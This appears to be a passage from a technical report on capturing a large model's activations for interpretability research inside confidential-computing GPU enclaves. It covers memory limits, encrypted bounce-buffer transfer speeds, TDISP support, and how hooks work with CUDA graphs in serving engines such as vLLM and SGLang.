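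Blackwell also loses multicast, which lets the NVLink switch add up results from several GPUs for them. The switch would need to read the data to do this, and on Blackwell it sits outside the protected area. Verma and Drean say that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches are inside, but NVIDIA's 2025 notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe setting. Teams that depend on multicast should test it on the exact driver they will use.

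Splitting the model across fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown from confidential mode. For Kimi K2.6 on B300s serving one request at a time, Verma and Drean found that a four-way split kept 59% of its normal speed in confidential mode and an eight-way split kept 46%. They used vLLM, a serving engine without NVIDIA's fixes for confidential mode. With a patched engine, NVIDIA lost only 1 to 7.5% of throughput on a 397-billion-parameter model, also on B300s. The comparison between the two splits is therefore more useful than the size of the losses Verma and Drean measured.

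Splitting each copy of the model across fewer GPUs can be a poor choice for interpretability because it uses more memory. Two copies of the trillion-parameter model, each split across four GPUs, would fill 2,000 GB of the 2,304 GB on eight B300s, leaving 304 GB. A single copy would leave 1,304 GB. Data-parallel attention with the experts spread across all eight GPUs avoids most of this duplication and sends less encrypted traffic. With 32,768-token prompts, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1.9% for a model arranged this way and 14.5% for a different model that split its attention across two GPUs. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models, but the loss also shrank as prompts got longer with data-parallel attention and generally grew with split attention.

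### Rack-scale systems

A rack-scale system connects many more than eight GPUs over NVLink, so a model can spread across them without using the network. NVIDIA's newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as one security domain, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection in the rack.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware is now available to rent. It arrived at the cloud company CoreWeave on October 1, 2026, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (ServerNews, 2026) gave November as the date for Google Cloud's version in Europe. Amazon's version became generally available on December 1, according to *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck,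 2026).

Vera Rubin racks may not be available to rent in confidential mode. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers, and that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use racks of B300-generation GPUs. Sina doesn't list the Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA's page says Rubin is supported but refers readers to a separate list for exact configurations. A team that wants a confidential Vera Rubin rack should get written confirmation from the cloud provider that all 72 GPUs can run as one enclave.

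Attestation also becomes harder at this scale. A talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system. The owner's key service needs to verify that attestation before it can release the weights to a whole rack.

A study using a confidential rack could keep both the model and a large set of activations in GPU memory. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) lists up to 13.5 TB of GPU memory for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Loading the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would leave 11.5 TB, enough for activations from about 800 million tokens at one layer or 13 million at all 61, before accounting for the KV cache and workspace. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 TB, enough for the model at 16 bits and all 14.3 TB of activations for a billion-token SAE at one layer. The SAE could then train on those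 activations repeatedly without the data leaving the GPUs.

The same October announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model's owner runs its own software on a dedicated server without a VM. This protects the owner's weights from the cloud provider but doesn't give a visiting researcher more memory. It also leaves the owner in control of the machine, so the researcher still needs a way to protect the test data.

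### Signs that a run is too tight

The first sign of a memory shortage often appears at startup, when the serving software reports how many tokens its KV cache can hold. If that number falls sharply after the researcher adds capture buffers, the buffers are taking memory from the cache, so the software runs fewer requests at once and throughput drops. If the cache fills up during a run, some engines pause a request and recompute its earlier tokens when they resume it. A recorder may then save those tokens twice, which can bias an SAE's training data without causing an error.

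Out-of-memory errors tend to appear on the longest prompts, which need the most workspace. A short test with typical prompts can therefore pass even if the real run fails hours later. The test should include the study's longest prompt, at the full batch size, with recording switched on.

Diagnosis is harder in an enclave because confidential mode disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing work on the GPU, so the researcher has to rely on memory totals and the engine's own logs. Low throughput can also come from earlier jobs, which Asad and Grunseid found could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state where it showed 100% utilization but ran slowly. One early run seemed to show a 16% loss from confidential mode when the true figure was 2%. Rebooting fixed the problem, but it also clears GPU memory, so the researcher must first save any results worth keeping.

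When memory is short, the researcher should start with cuts that leave the data unchanged:

1. Remove waste, such as duplicate recordings from several GPUs and logits that nobody will use.
2. Shorten the maximum context, if the prompts allow it, and run fewer requests at once. In the worked example, reducing the limit from 32,768 to 8,192 tokens frees 55 GB, room for another 3.9 million tokens at one layer.
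3. Use smaller capture buffers and process them more often, for example by adding each batch to a running average.
4. Record fewer layers or tokens, or store activations at 8 bits after testing the effect on a sample. These cuts lose information, so the choice depends on the research question.
5. Reduce the precision of the model's weights. This frees the most memory, 744 GB when the 744-billion-parameter model goes from 16 to 8 bits, but it also changes the activations under study.

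Running the model at lower precision is harmless if the owner already deploys it that way. Otherwise the team would be studying a slightly different model from the one people use, so a larger server is the better choice.

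## Moving activations from GPU to CPU through encrypted buffers

Activations that don't fit in GPU memory have to go to the CPU. On an ordinary server, the GPU can write them directly into the program's memory at about 50 GB/s. In an enclave, the GPU has to encrypt them and write them to a shared staging area, where a CPU core reads and decrypts them. On recent servers, this cuts the speed to about 10 GB/s per GPU. That speed is plenty for one layer of the running example, but recording all 61 layers at full speed requires several GPUs' connections at once.

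### The path of one block of activations

Suppose the recording code has collected the residual stream after layer 20 for 1,170 tokens, a block of about 16.8 MB. It would usually be moved by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes the server's memory without involving the CPU. A confidential VM can't allow this for its private memory, because the machine's operator might control the device. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that TDX and SEV-SNP let devices reach only the memory pages that the VM has marked as shared. Anyone who attached a bus analyzer to the PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU could also read unencrypted data on it.

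The driver therefore uses a bounce buffer, an area of shared host memory that both the GPU and the VM can reach. The block travels in four steps:

1. It starts in the GPU's protected memory. In confidential mode, the GPU's compute units can't write anywhere else, and trying to do so causes a memory fault. Recording code therefore can't skip the remaining steps by writing activations directly to the host.
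2. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, encrypts the block with AES-GCM. This cipher also produces a tag that exposes any later change to the data.
3. The copy engine writes the encrypted block into the bounce buffer by DMA. The operator can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext there.
4. A CPU core inside the confidential VM checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to private memory, which has its own encryption.

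NVIDIA's CUDA driver is closed source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this route on an H100 by intercepting calls to OpenSSL, a common encryption library. They found that each copy engine has separate keys for the two directions and a counter that advances with every message. If an attacker records a block and sends it again, the counter makes it fail the check. Asad and Grunseid also observed OpenSSL calls on a B200 system. While they copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU, the VM made 17,505 decryption calls of about half a megabyte each. At that size, the driver would split the 16.8 MB block into about 32 pieces.

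Encryption doesn't hide how much data is moving, or when. Gu and colleagues found that on one control path, the time a transfer took roughly indicated its size. If a researcher copied one token's vector at a time, an operator who could see the sizes might work out the model's hidden width. Copying blocks of a fixed size would reveal less.

### Why an asynchronous copy can block

Programs usually request copies asynchronously. A CPU thread queues the copy and continues while the copy engine does the work. In an enclave, a CPU core still has to decrypt the data after the copy engine finishes. Verma and Drean explain that the request can then block the thread that made it until the data is ready. In a serving engine, that thread is often the scheduler, which also prepares the model's next step, so the GPU sits idle while the scheduler is blocked.

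This can happen even when the copy is tiny. After each decoding step, the scheduler reads back the new tokens, which are a few kilobytes at most. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 with 64 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode raised the time per token from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds and lowered GPU utilization from 74% to 57%. They attribute both changes to this readback.

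Recorded activations are much larger. With 32 simultaneous requests, each decoding step of the running example produces 28 MB across all 61 layers, which takes about 3 milliseconds to copy. In Asad and Grunseid's test of a 120-billion-parameter model, a step at that load took about 16 milliseconds, so waiting for the copy would lengthen it by nearly a fifth. An 8,192-token prompt produces 7.2 GB, enough to block the scheduler for 0.7 seconds.

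### How fast the encrypted path is

Published speeds for encrypted copies range from 3 to 15 GB/s, and much of the difference seems to come from the CPU. NVIDIA reported roughly 4 GB/s for its early H100 software and named CPU encryption as the limit. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog found that one core of their CPU could encrypt 3.36 GB/s and that their fastest copy ran at 3.03 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid used a newer CPU that could encrypt 13.9 GB/s on one core, and their large copies ran at about 10 GB/s.

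| Test | Hardware | Direction | Confidential mode | Normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | H100, early software | Not stated | About 4 GB/s | – |
| Yang and colleagues, peak | H100, Xeon 6530 at 2.1 GHz | CPU to GPU | 3.0 GB/s | – |
| Asad and Grunseid, one thread | B200, Xeon 6767P | GPU to CPU | 10.7 GB/s | – |
| Asad and Grunseid, one thread | B200, Xeon 6767P | CPU to GPU | 10.2 GB/s | – |
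| Asad and Grunseid, size not stated | B200, Xeon 6767P | CPU to GPU | 3.5 GB/s | 51.6 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | CPU to GPU | 4–11 GB/s | 55.7 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pageable memory | B300 | CPU to GPU | 15.0 GB/s | 19.2 GB/s |

Yang and colleagues fixed their CPU at 2.1 GHz and switched off its automatic speed boost to get repeatable results, so the chip would normally run faster. But clock speed alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in encryption speed. Asad and Grunseid's setup also used VAES, instructions that encrypt several blocks of data at once, while Yang and colleagues mention only the older AES-NI instructions.

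The GPU generation seems to matter less. Verma and Drean found that pinned copies kept about 18% of their normal speed on Hopper and about 20% on Blackwell. A team using H100s with a recent CPU and recent software may therefore exceed NVIDIA's early figure of 4 GB/s.

Asad and Grunseid's 3.5 GB/s is harder to interpret, because they don't give the transfer size or the number of threads behind it. Their test of different sizes offers one possible explanation. The times below are calculated from the speeds they measured.

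| Size of copy | Speed | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1.8 ms |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7.0 ms |

A speed of 3.5 GB/s would be consistent with copies of 64 to 256 KB, and is close to the bottom of Verma and Drean's range for pinned memory. For planning, 10 GB/s is a fair estimate for large copies on a recent server, and 3.5 to 4 GB/s is a sensible pessimistic one.

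Small copies are slow because each one has a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid estimate the time to set up the cipher at 3 to 6 microseconds, but a 4 KB copy and a 64 KB copy each take more than 30 microseconds in total. Most of the fixed delay must therefore come from other steps, such as sending the command to the GPU.

Using more CPU threads doesn't help, because each GPU has a single encrypted session that runs on one core. When Asad and Grunseid used 16 threads, the GPU-to-CPU copies needed to record activations slowed slightly, to 9.8 GB/s. The CPU-to-GPU copies needed to load them back slowed much more, to 5.4 GB/s.

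Verma and Drean measured 15 GB/s for pageable memory, which is faster than one core of Asad and Grunseid's CPU could encrypt data. Verma and Drean don't name their CPU, so it may have had faster cores, or the driver may have used more than one.

Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, which gives them a reason to report small overheads, yet both report steep losses. Verma and Drean's pinned copies ran at about a fifth of their normal speed, and Asad and Grunseid reported a slowdown of about 15 to 19 times in the comparison that gave 3.5 GB/s. Academic researchers also measured large slowdowns. Yang and colleagues found that copies in a set of benchmark programs took 5.8 times as long on average in confidential mode, ranging from 1.2 to 19.7 times. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly switched one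 H100 between three language models of 16 to 27 GB. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because models loaded faster.

These academic tests used H100s, so they don't confirm the 10 GB/s figure for newer machines. A team should measure the speed on the server it will use, copying from GPU to CPU in blocks of the size it plans to record. It should time the copies with an ordinary clock, because CUDA's event timers can return negative values in confidential mode. NVIDIA restricts precise timers in that mode so that attackers can't use timing to learn secrets.

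### Pinned and pageable memory

A program's memory is normally pageable, which means the operating system can move its pages or write them to disk. A program can instead ask for pinned memory, which stays in one place so that a device can safely use DMA on it. Outside an enclave, pinned memory is the standard choice for fast copies, and in Verma and Drean's tests it was almost three times as fast as pageable memory.

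Inside an enclave, pinning brings no such benefit because the GPU can't reach the VM's private memory whether it is pinned or not. Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between pinned and pageable memory. Verma and Drean found pageable memory faster, at 15 GB/s compared with 4 to 11 GB/s for pinned. They don't know why, but they guess that NVIDIA hasn't optimized the pinned path. Yang and colleagues suggest that, in confidential mode, the driver treats pinned memory as unified memory, whose pages move between CPU and GPU on demand and must each be encrypted.

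Verma and Drean tested only copies to the GPU, so a researcher recording activations should try both pageable and pinned memory for copies from the GPU to the CPU. Pageable memory is the better default. Asad and Grunseid say their VMs didn't support pinned buffers, and they removed requests for pinned buffers from their serving software.

Using unified memory directly for activations that overflow the GPU is a much bigger mistake. The program needs no explicit copies, but Yang and colleagues found that GPU programs using unified memory in confidential mode ran 189 times slower on average, because the GPU kept stopping to wait for encrypted pages.

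Allocating GPU memory was also slower in the same tests, taking 5.7 times as long as normal, and freeing it took 10.5 times as long. Recording code should therefore allocate its buffers once, at the start, and reuse them.

### Transfer times for the running example

The table shows how long some of the studies sized earlier would take to move their data from GPU to CPU. The last column assumes eight GPUs copying at once at 10 GB/s each. Asad and Grunseid recommend spreading the work across GPUs this way but don't report a test of all eight together, so that column is a best case.

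| Study | Data | One GPU at 4 GB/s | One GPU at 10 GB/s | Eight GPUs at 80 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for made-up answers | 57 GB | 14 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| Sparse codes, one layer, a billion tokens | 0.6 TB | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute | 8 seconds |
| Residual stream, one layer, a billion tokens | 14.3 TB | 1 hour | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 300 million tokens | 525 TB | 36 hours | 15 hours | 1.8 hours |
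| Residual stream, 61 layers, a billion tokens | 874 TB | 2.5 days | 24 hours | 3 hours |
| SAE suite, 8 billion tokens | 21 PB | 61 days | 24 days | 3 days |

These transfer times matter if the model produces data faster than the connection can carry it. At an assumed 50,000 tokens per second, the model processes a billion tokens in 5.6 hours. Recording one layer produces about 0.7 GB/s, which a single GPU's connection can easily carry even in the pessimistic case. Recording all 61 layers produces about 44 GB/s, more than four times what one connection can carry. If all the data left through one GPU, the run would take 24 hours instead of 5.6.

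A model generates output much more slowly than it reads text, so fewer activations cross the connection each second. At the 2,500 output tokens per second that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s, all 61 layers of the running example would produce only 2.2 GB/s of activations. A study of the model's own answers can therefore probably record every layer through one GPU, but a study that runs a large body of existing text through the model can't do so at full speed.

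### Keeping up with the model

The most effective remedy is to have the GPU reduce the data before copying it. Recording four layers instead of 61 cuts the data rate from 44 GB/s to 2.9 GB/s. If the study needs only a probe's score for each token, the GPU can compute the score and send 4 bytes instead of 14,336. Any compression also has to happen on the GPU, because encrypted data looks random and won't compress.

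Sparse codes would reduce the data rate for all 61 layers to 1.8 GB/s, but the SAEs have to be in GPU memory to produce them. Each million-latent SAE takes 29 GB, so a full set would take 1.8 TB. This option suits only a handful of layers, and only once someone has trained the SAEs.

The next step is to **copy in large blocks**. Copying one token's vectors from 61 layers separately would take about 2 milliseconds, nearly all of it fixed overhead. Copying them together as one 0.87 MB block takes roughly 0.13 milliseconds. Blocks of 16 MB reach almost the full transfer speed, and larger ones gain little. For one layer, 16 MB holds vectors for about 1,170 tokens. A study that records one layer while generating text for 32 requests gets only 32 vectors per step, so it should accumulate vectors on the GPU for about 37 steps before copying.

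If one connection still isn't enough, the recorder can spread the copies over several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, every GPU already has a full copy of the residual stream, so each of eight GPUs can save seven or eight of the 61 layers without first moving activations between GPUs. At 50,000 tokens per second, a GPU that saves eight layers sends 5.7 GB/s, well under 10 GB/s. On a server limited to 4 GB/s per GPU, the recorder would still fall behind, and the team would have to record fewer layers or run the model more slowly.

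With data-parallel attention, each GPU can save the activations for its own requests, so the load is even only if the requests are divided evenly among the GPUs. In either arrangement, each active connection uses most of a CPU core for decryption, so the team should leave eight cores free when recording from eight GPUs.

Finally, the recorder should **move the copies to a worker thread**. Each copy then blocks only the worker, so the scheduler can keep preparing the model's next step. When Asad and Grunseid made this change for the token readback on a single GPU, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. For activations, the recorder needs at least two buffers on the GPU so the model can fill one while the worker copies the other. It must not reuse a buffer until the worker has finished with it, or newer activations will overwrite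 older ones without an error message.

A worker thread lets the model keep running during transfers but doesn't make the connection faster. If activations from all 61 layers left through one GPU at 50,000 tokens per second, the backlog would grow by 34 GB every second and fill the 181 GB left over in the earlier H200 budget in about five seconds. The recorder should slow the model down when its buffers are nearly full. It should never silently drop activations, because the dropped ones would tend to come from the busiest parts of the run, which could bias the sample.

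The GPU's computation must also last as long as the copying to hide the time it takes. Yang and colleagues found it harder to overlap copies of 512 MB and 1 GB with computation in confidential mode than in normal mode, especially when each piece of computation was short. Splitting the work into more parallel streams helped, but less than in normal mode. Copies should therefore be easier to hide while the GPU processes a long prompt than during short decoding steps.

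### TDISP and TDX Connect

Data goes through the bounce buffer because the CPU doesn't let the GPU access the enclave's private memory. TDISP, the standard that lets a device join an enclave, is meant to change that. It works with SPDM, which checks the device's identity and firmware, and IDE, which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. The CPU needs matching features, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO.

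Gu and colleagues describe how a GPU would join a confidential VM. The host assigns the GPU to the VM, and a trusted component on the CPU side requests signed evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware. The component checks this evidence and passes it to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. Once accepted, the GPU marks its PCIe messages as trusted, and the CPU lets it use DMA on the private memory assigned to it while continuing to block other devices.

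The copy engine would then send the 16.8 MB block directly to the VM's private memory, and the hardware at each end of the link would handle encryption and decryption. No CPU core would have to decrypt the block, so asynchronous copies could run in the background again and pinned memory could regain its advantage. If speeds came close to the 51.6 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured without confidential mode, one GPU could move the 874 TB in under five hours instead of 24.

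The technology has been slow to arrive. SecurityWeek's *Intel TDX Connect Bridges the CPU-GPU Security Gap* reported that Intel was adding TDX Connect to its Xeon 6 processors, that NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell, and that Microsoft's version for its cloud was in early development. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed TDISP as an alternative to bounce buffers on Blackwell if the CPU, firmware and driver supported it, but elsewhere in the same paper they called it a future option.

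Software support was still incomplete in 2026. Linux 6.19, released in February, added the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver 590 still used only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. In June, Verma and Drean were using the newer driver 595 but still waiting for support in Linux and other software. Asad and Grunseid used the same driver version, and their system also lacked TDISP.

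Much of what is missing is probably software. Asad and Grunseid's server had B200s and a Xeon 6. In *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, Ferron-Jones and Middleton, who work for Intel and NVIDIA, say Xeon 6 is already prepared for TDX Connect, though the software still has to mature. They present bounce buffers as the solution for production use today on GPUs from the H100 to the B300, and name Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle as cloud providers already using them.

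A study planned for late 2026 should therefore assume it will need bounce buffers, unless the cloud provider confirms that TDISP works on the exact combination of CPU, GPU, driver and operating system it rents out. The team can check this by timing one large copy to pinned memory with confidential mode on. A speed near 50 GB/s would suggest that the GPU is writing directly to private memory. If the speed is near 10 GB/s, the data is almost certainly still going through a bounce buffer.

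## Recording activations while the model runs

Before activations cross the encrypted link, the researcher has to copy them out of the running model into a buffer on the GPU. The usual method makes the serving engine run in a slower mode, which an enclave slows further. Two newer approaches avoid most of this slowdown. One records activations only while the model processes input text, and the other builds the copy into the engine's recorded GPU commands.

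### How a hook copies an activation

Researchers run most open models with PyTorch, a Python library that represents a model as nested modules, such as a layer or the MLP block inside it. A hook is a Python function that PyTorch calls each time a module finishes. To record the residual stream after layer 20, the researcher attaches a hook to that layer. The hook receives the layer's output and copies it to a separate buffer, because the engine soon reuses the memory that held the original. The model then continues with layer 21.

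Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a hook can only reach a module's inputs and outputs. Attention patterns are even harder to record because fast attention code such as FlashAttention never writes them in full to GPU memory, so recording them means changing the attention code itself. The tool described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving the queries and keys, then recomputing the patterns for a few chosen heads.

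The recorder must also match each activation to its prompt, because serving engines combine tokens from many requests in one forward pass. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live engines, points out that a recorder has to recover the request and token position for every row of activations. If three requests contribute five, three and one tokens, layer 20 outputs a table of nine rows, one per token. The recorder needs the three request IDs and the boundaries between requests (after rows 5 and 8). Engines also split long prompts into chunks, so one document's activations can arrive over several passes.

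### Why a replayed graph skips the hook

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. In eager mode, the CPU runs the model's Python code and sends the GPU a launch command for each kernel. Generating one token takes hundreds to thousands of launches, and many kernels finish so quickly that the GPU waits for the next command.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine can replay with one command. According to *Foundry* (2026), a paper on making serving engines start faster, engines usually make one by running a few warm-up passes and then an ordinary forward pass in capture mode. During that pass, CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, records every kernel launch and copy and the dependencies between them.

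The Python code runs only while the engine records the CUDA graph. On replay, the GPU repeats the recorded operations without returning to Python, so PyTorch never calls the hook. Tools built on Python hooks therefore turn CUDA graphs off and run every step in eager mode.

### What eager mode costs in an enclave

In confidential mode, each launch command travels to the GPU over an encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch on one B200 in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. With eight GPUs in the enclave, a launch took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean found a similar increase on B300s, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, while on Hopper the time only doubled. Most of the added time came from setup before the encryption, and they don't know why it takes so long on Blackwell.

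To see how these delays add up, Asad and Grunseid wrote a synthetic decoding step with 36 layers and about 181 launches, without Python or a serving engine. They also ran a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, in vLLM. Both tests used one B200 and eight requests at a time. The vLLM times below are calculated from the tokens per second they report.

| Decoding step | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
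| Synthetic, eager | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| Synthetic, one CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM, eager | 32.5 ms | 63.0 ms | 1.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM, CUDA graphs | 4.5 ms | 6.8 ms | 1.50 |

Graphs helped vLLM less than they helped the synthetic step because vLLM splits its recorded graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds each, those commands account for nearly all of the added 2.3 milliseconds. In the eager synthetic step, each launch took about 20 microseconds longer, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum.

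Most of the slowdown from eager mode occurs even without encryption. In vLLM, an eager step took about 7 times as long as a graphed one in normal mode, and about 9 times as long in confidential mode. The synthetic step had almost no such gap in normal mode, probably because it has no Python code to run before each launch.

A launch takes the same time however many tokens the kernel processes. Suppose a forward pass of the running example needs 1,000 launches at 31 microseconds each. If 32 requests are each generating a token, the launches take about 1 millisecond per token. If the pass processes 8,192 tokens of a prompt, they take about 4 microseconds per token. Eager mode is therefore far less of a problem for a study that only processes existing text.

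### The GLM-5.1 test

The closest direct test of interpretability in an enclave comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, and Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) is Tinfoil's account of the test. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s with hooks from vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute.

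McCann-Sayles and Verma's detailed results give a 33.4% overhead for GLM-5.1 in confidential mode. They also put the overhead for that model at 33 to 38%, but the 38.3% figure and the times in seconds appear to come from a second model that they don't name.

| Configuration | Second model, normal mode | Second model, confidential mode | Second model, overhead | GLM-5.1, overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
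| Plain vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not reported |
| vLLM-Lens, which requires eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

For the second model, eager mode alone raised the overhead to 33.1%, and adding the hooks raised it by about 5 points more. Some of that increase may be noise, since in normal mode the run with hooks was slightly faster than the one without. McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that nearly all of the overhead comes from eager mode. That is probably also true of GLM-5.1, but there is no eager-only result to confirm it.

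The percentages compare confidential mode with normal mode in the same configuration, so they leave out the slowdown that eager mode causes in both modes. Inside the enclave, the second model took 0.494 seconds with CUDA graphs and 2.168 seconds with vLLM-Lens, 4.4 times as long. A team that budgets for a third more machine time based on the headline figure could have far too little.

The overhead without hooks also varies. McCann-Sayles and Verma say 5 to 7% is typical for ordinary inference in confidential mode. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured gaps of 11.5 to 20.2% on a single H100 with a fixed number of requests running. Eager mode would probably add more overhead on Blackwell than it did on the H200s, because confidential mode slows each kernel launch more on Blackwell.

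### vLLM-Lens

According to Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-lens*, the researcher adds a list of layers to a request, and the tool attaches hooks to the model if they are not already there. During each forward pass, the tool uses vLLM's table of token boundaries and request IDs to apply each operation only to the rows of the request that specified it. It moves the activations to CPU memory and compresses them losslessly. When the request finishes, the tool discards activations for any surplus tokens that vLLM computed ahead of time and returns the rest with the model's answer. In an enclave, returning them this way would send raw activations to the researcher unless the owner's export controls intercepted them.

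With tensor parallelism, vLLM-Lens records on only one GPU, which avoids storing duplicates of the residual stream. All the activations then presumably leave through that GPU's single encrypted channel, which would limit the recording rate, though the documentation doesn't discuss this. At 10 GB/s, the channel could carry all 61 layers of the running example for about 11,400 tokens per second, or for about 4,600 at the pessimistic 4 GB/s. Either rate is enough for text generation, but a fast run over existing text could exceed it. The lossless compression wouldn't help, because it happens after the activations reach the CPU.

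Making many small copies could be a bigger problem. If the tool copies each request's rows from each layer separately, 32 requests and 61 layers would need 1,952 copies per decoding step. At roughly 32 microseconds each in confidential mode, the copies would take about 60 milliseconds, several times as long as an ordinary step. The GLM-5.1 test doesn't show whether this delay would occur, because McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say how many layers Pour Demain recorded. A short trial with the study's full list of layers would show whether it does.

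Outside an enclave, vLLM-Lens ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM in a test by its developers. They generated 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU and recorded one layer's activations for every token. On the same task, vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as hooks in the standard Hugging Face library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool. The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the comparison, which may have skewed the results in its favor.

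The 20% slowdown is much smaller than the 3.6-fold difference between eager and graphed execution in Tinfoil's second model, probably because of batch size. With 1,000 completions to generate, vLLM can process many requests together, so each kernel launch does more work. The same should hold inside an enclave, so a study with hooks should run as many requests at once as GPU memory allows.

### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

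The interpretability company Goodfire has recorded activations at the scale of the running example, though its account doesn't involve an enclave. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an overnight run that collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model, for use in training an SAE.

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source serving engine similar to vLLM, to record activations. Recording only during prefill, when the model reads its prompt, made the job much easier. An SAE also needs activations from the model's answers, but these can be written in advance and included in the prompt. Prefill handles thousands of tokens per pass and gains little from CUDA graphs, so Goodfire left graph support out of its recorder.

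The engineers chose to record the residual stream just after each layer's MLP block adds its output. At that point the eight GPUs have already combined their partial results, so the recorder doesn't have to assemble a vector from eight pieces. Each activation then moves through three stages:

1. The forward pass copies it into a staging buffer on the GPU, using memory that the recorder allocated in advance, and adds a small record of where it came from to a queue.
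2. A separate CPU thread waits until that copy is complete and moves the activation to pinned CPU memory.
3. A writer thread splits each batch back into separate documents, labels every token with its position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The result took about 33 TB on disk. At the running example's width, 3 billion 16-bit vectors come to 43 TB, so the raw data was about 1.3 times the size of the files. That ratio is close to the best that Sun and colleagues reached with lossless compression of activations.

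Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten servers finished in about six hours. That speed works out to 0.2 GB/s of uncompressed activations per server, or 2 GB/s for all ten. **An enclave's encrypted link could easily carry each server's share**, which is 2% of the capacity of one GPU's connection on a recent server and 5% in the pessimistic case. Recording all 61 layers at the same speed would produce 12.2 GB/s per server, which is too much for one GPU's connection on a recent server but well within the capacity of two.

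The launches shouldn't slow such a run much either. At 14,000 tokens per second, an 8,192-token pass takes about 0.6 seconds. A thousand launches at 31 microseconds each would take 5% of that, and the CPU can send many of them while the GPU is still doing earlier work. Goodfire's separate copying thread already suits an enclave, but pageable memory should replace the pinned memory.

An enclave study may have only one server, which would take about 60 hours to process the same 3 billion tokens. With more servers, each could run a full copy of the model on a different share of the text, so no activations would have to pass between them.

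### Choosing a design for a new tool

**Recording during prefill** is the best starting point for any study that can use finished text. To study the model's own answers, the team first generates them at full speed with CUDA graphs and no hooks, then runs the prompts and answers through the model again with recording on. This processes each answer token twice, but prefill takes much less GPU time per token than generation.

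vLLM now has a built-in feature that may be enough for this. vLLM's *extract hidden states* lists offline analysis of model internals among its uses, and ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains that it saves selected layers to files along with the token IDs. ProjectDMX, which develops a competing tool, names recording during generation as something its own tool adds. Using a standard feature would also give the model's owner less custom code to review.

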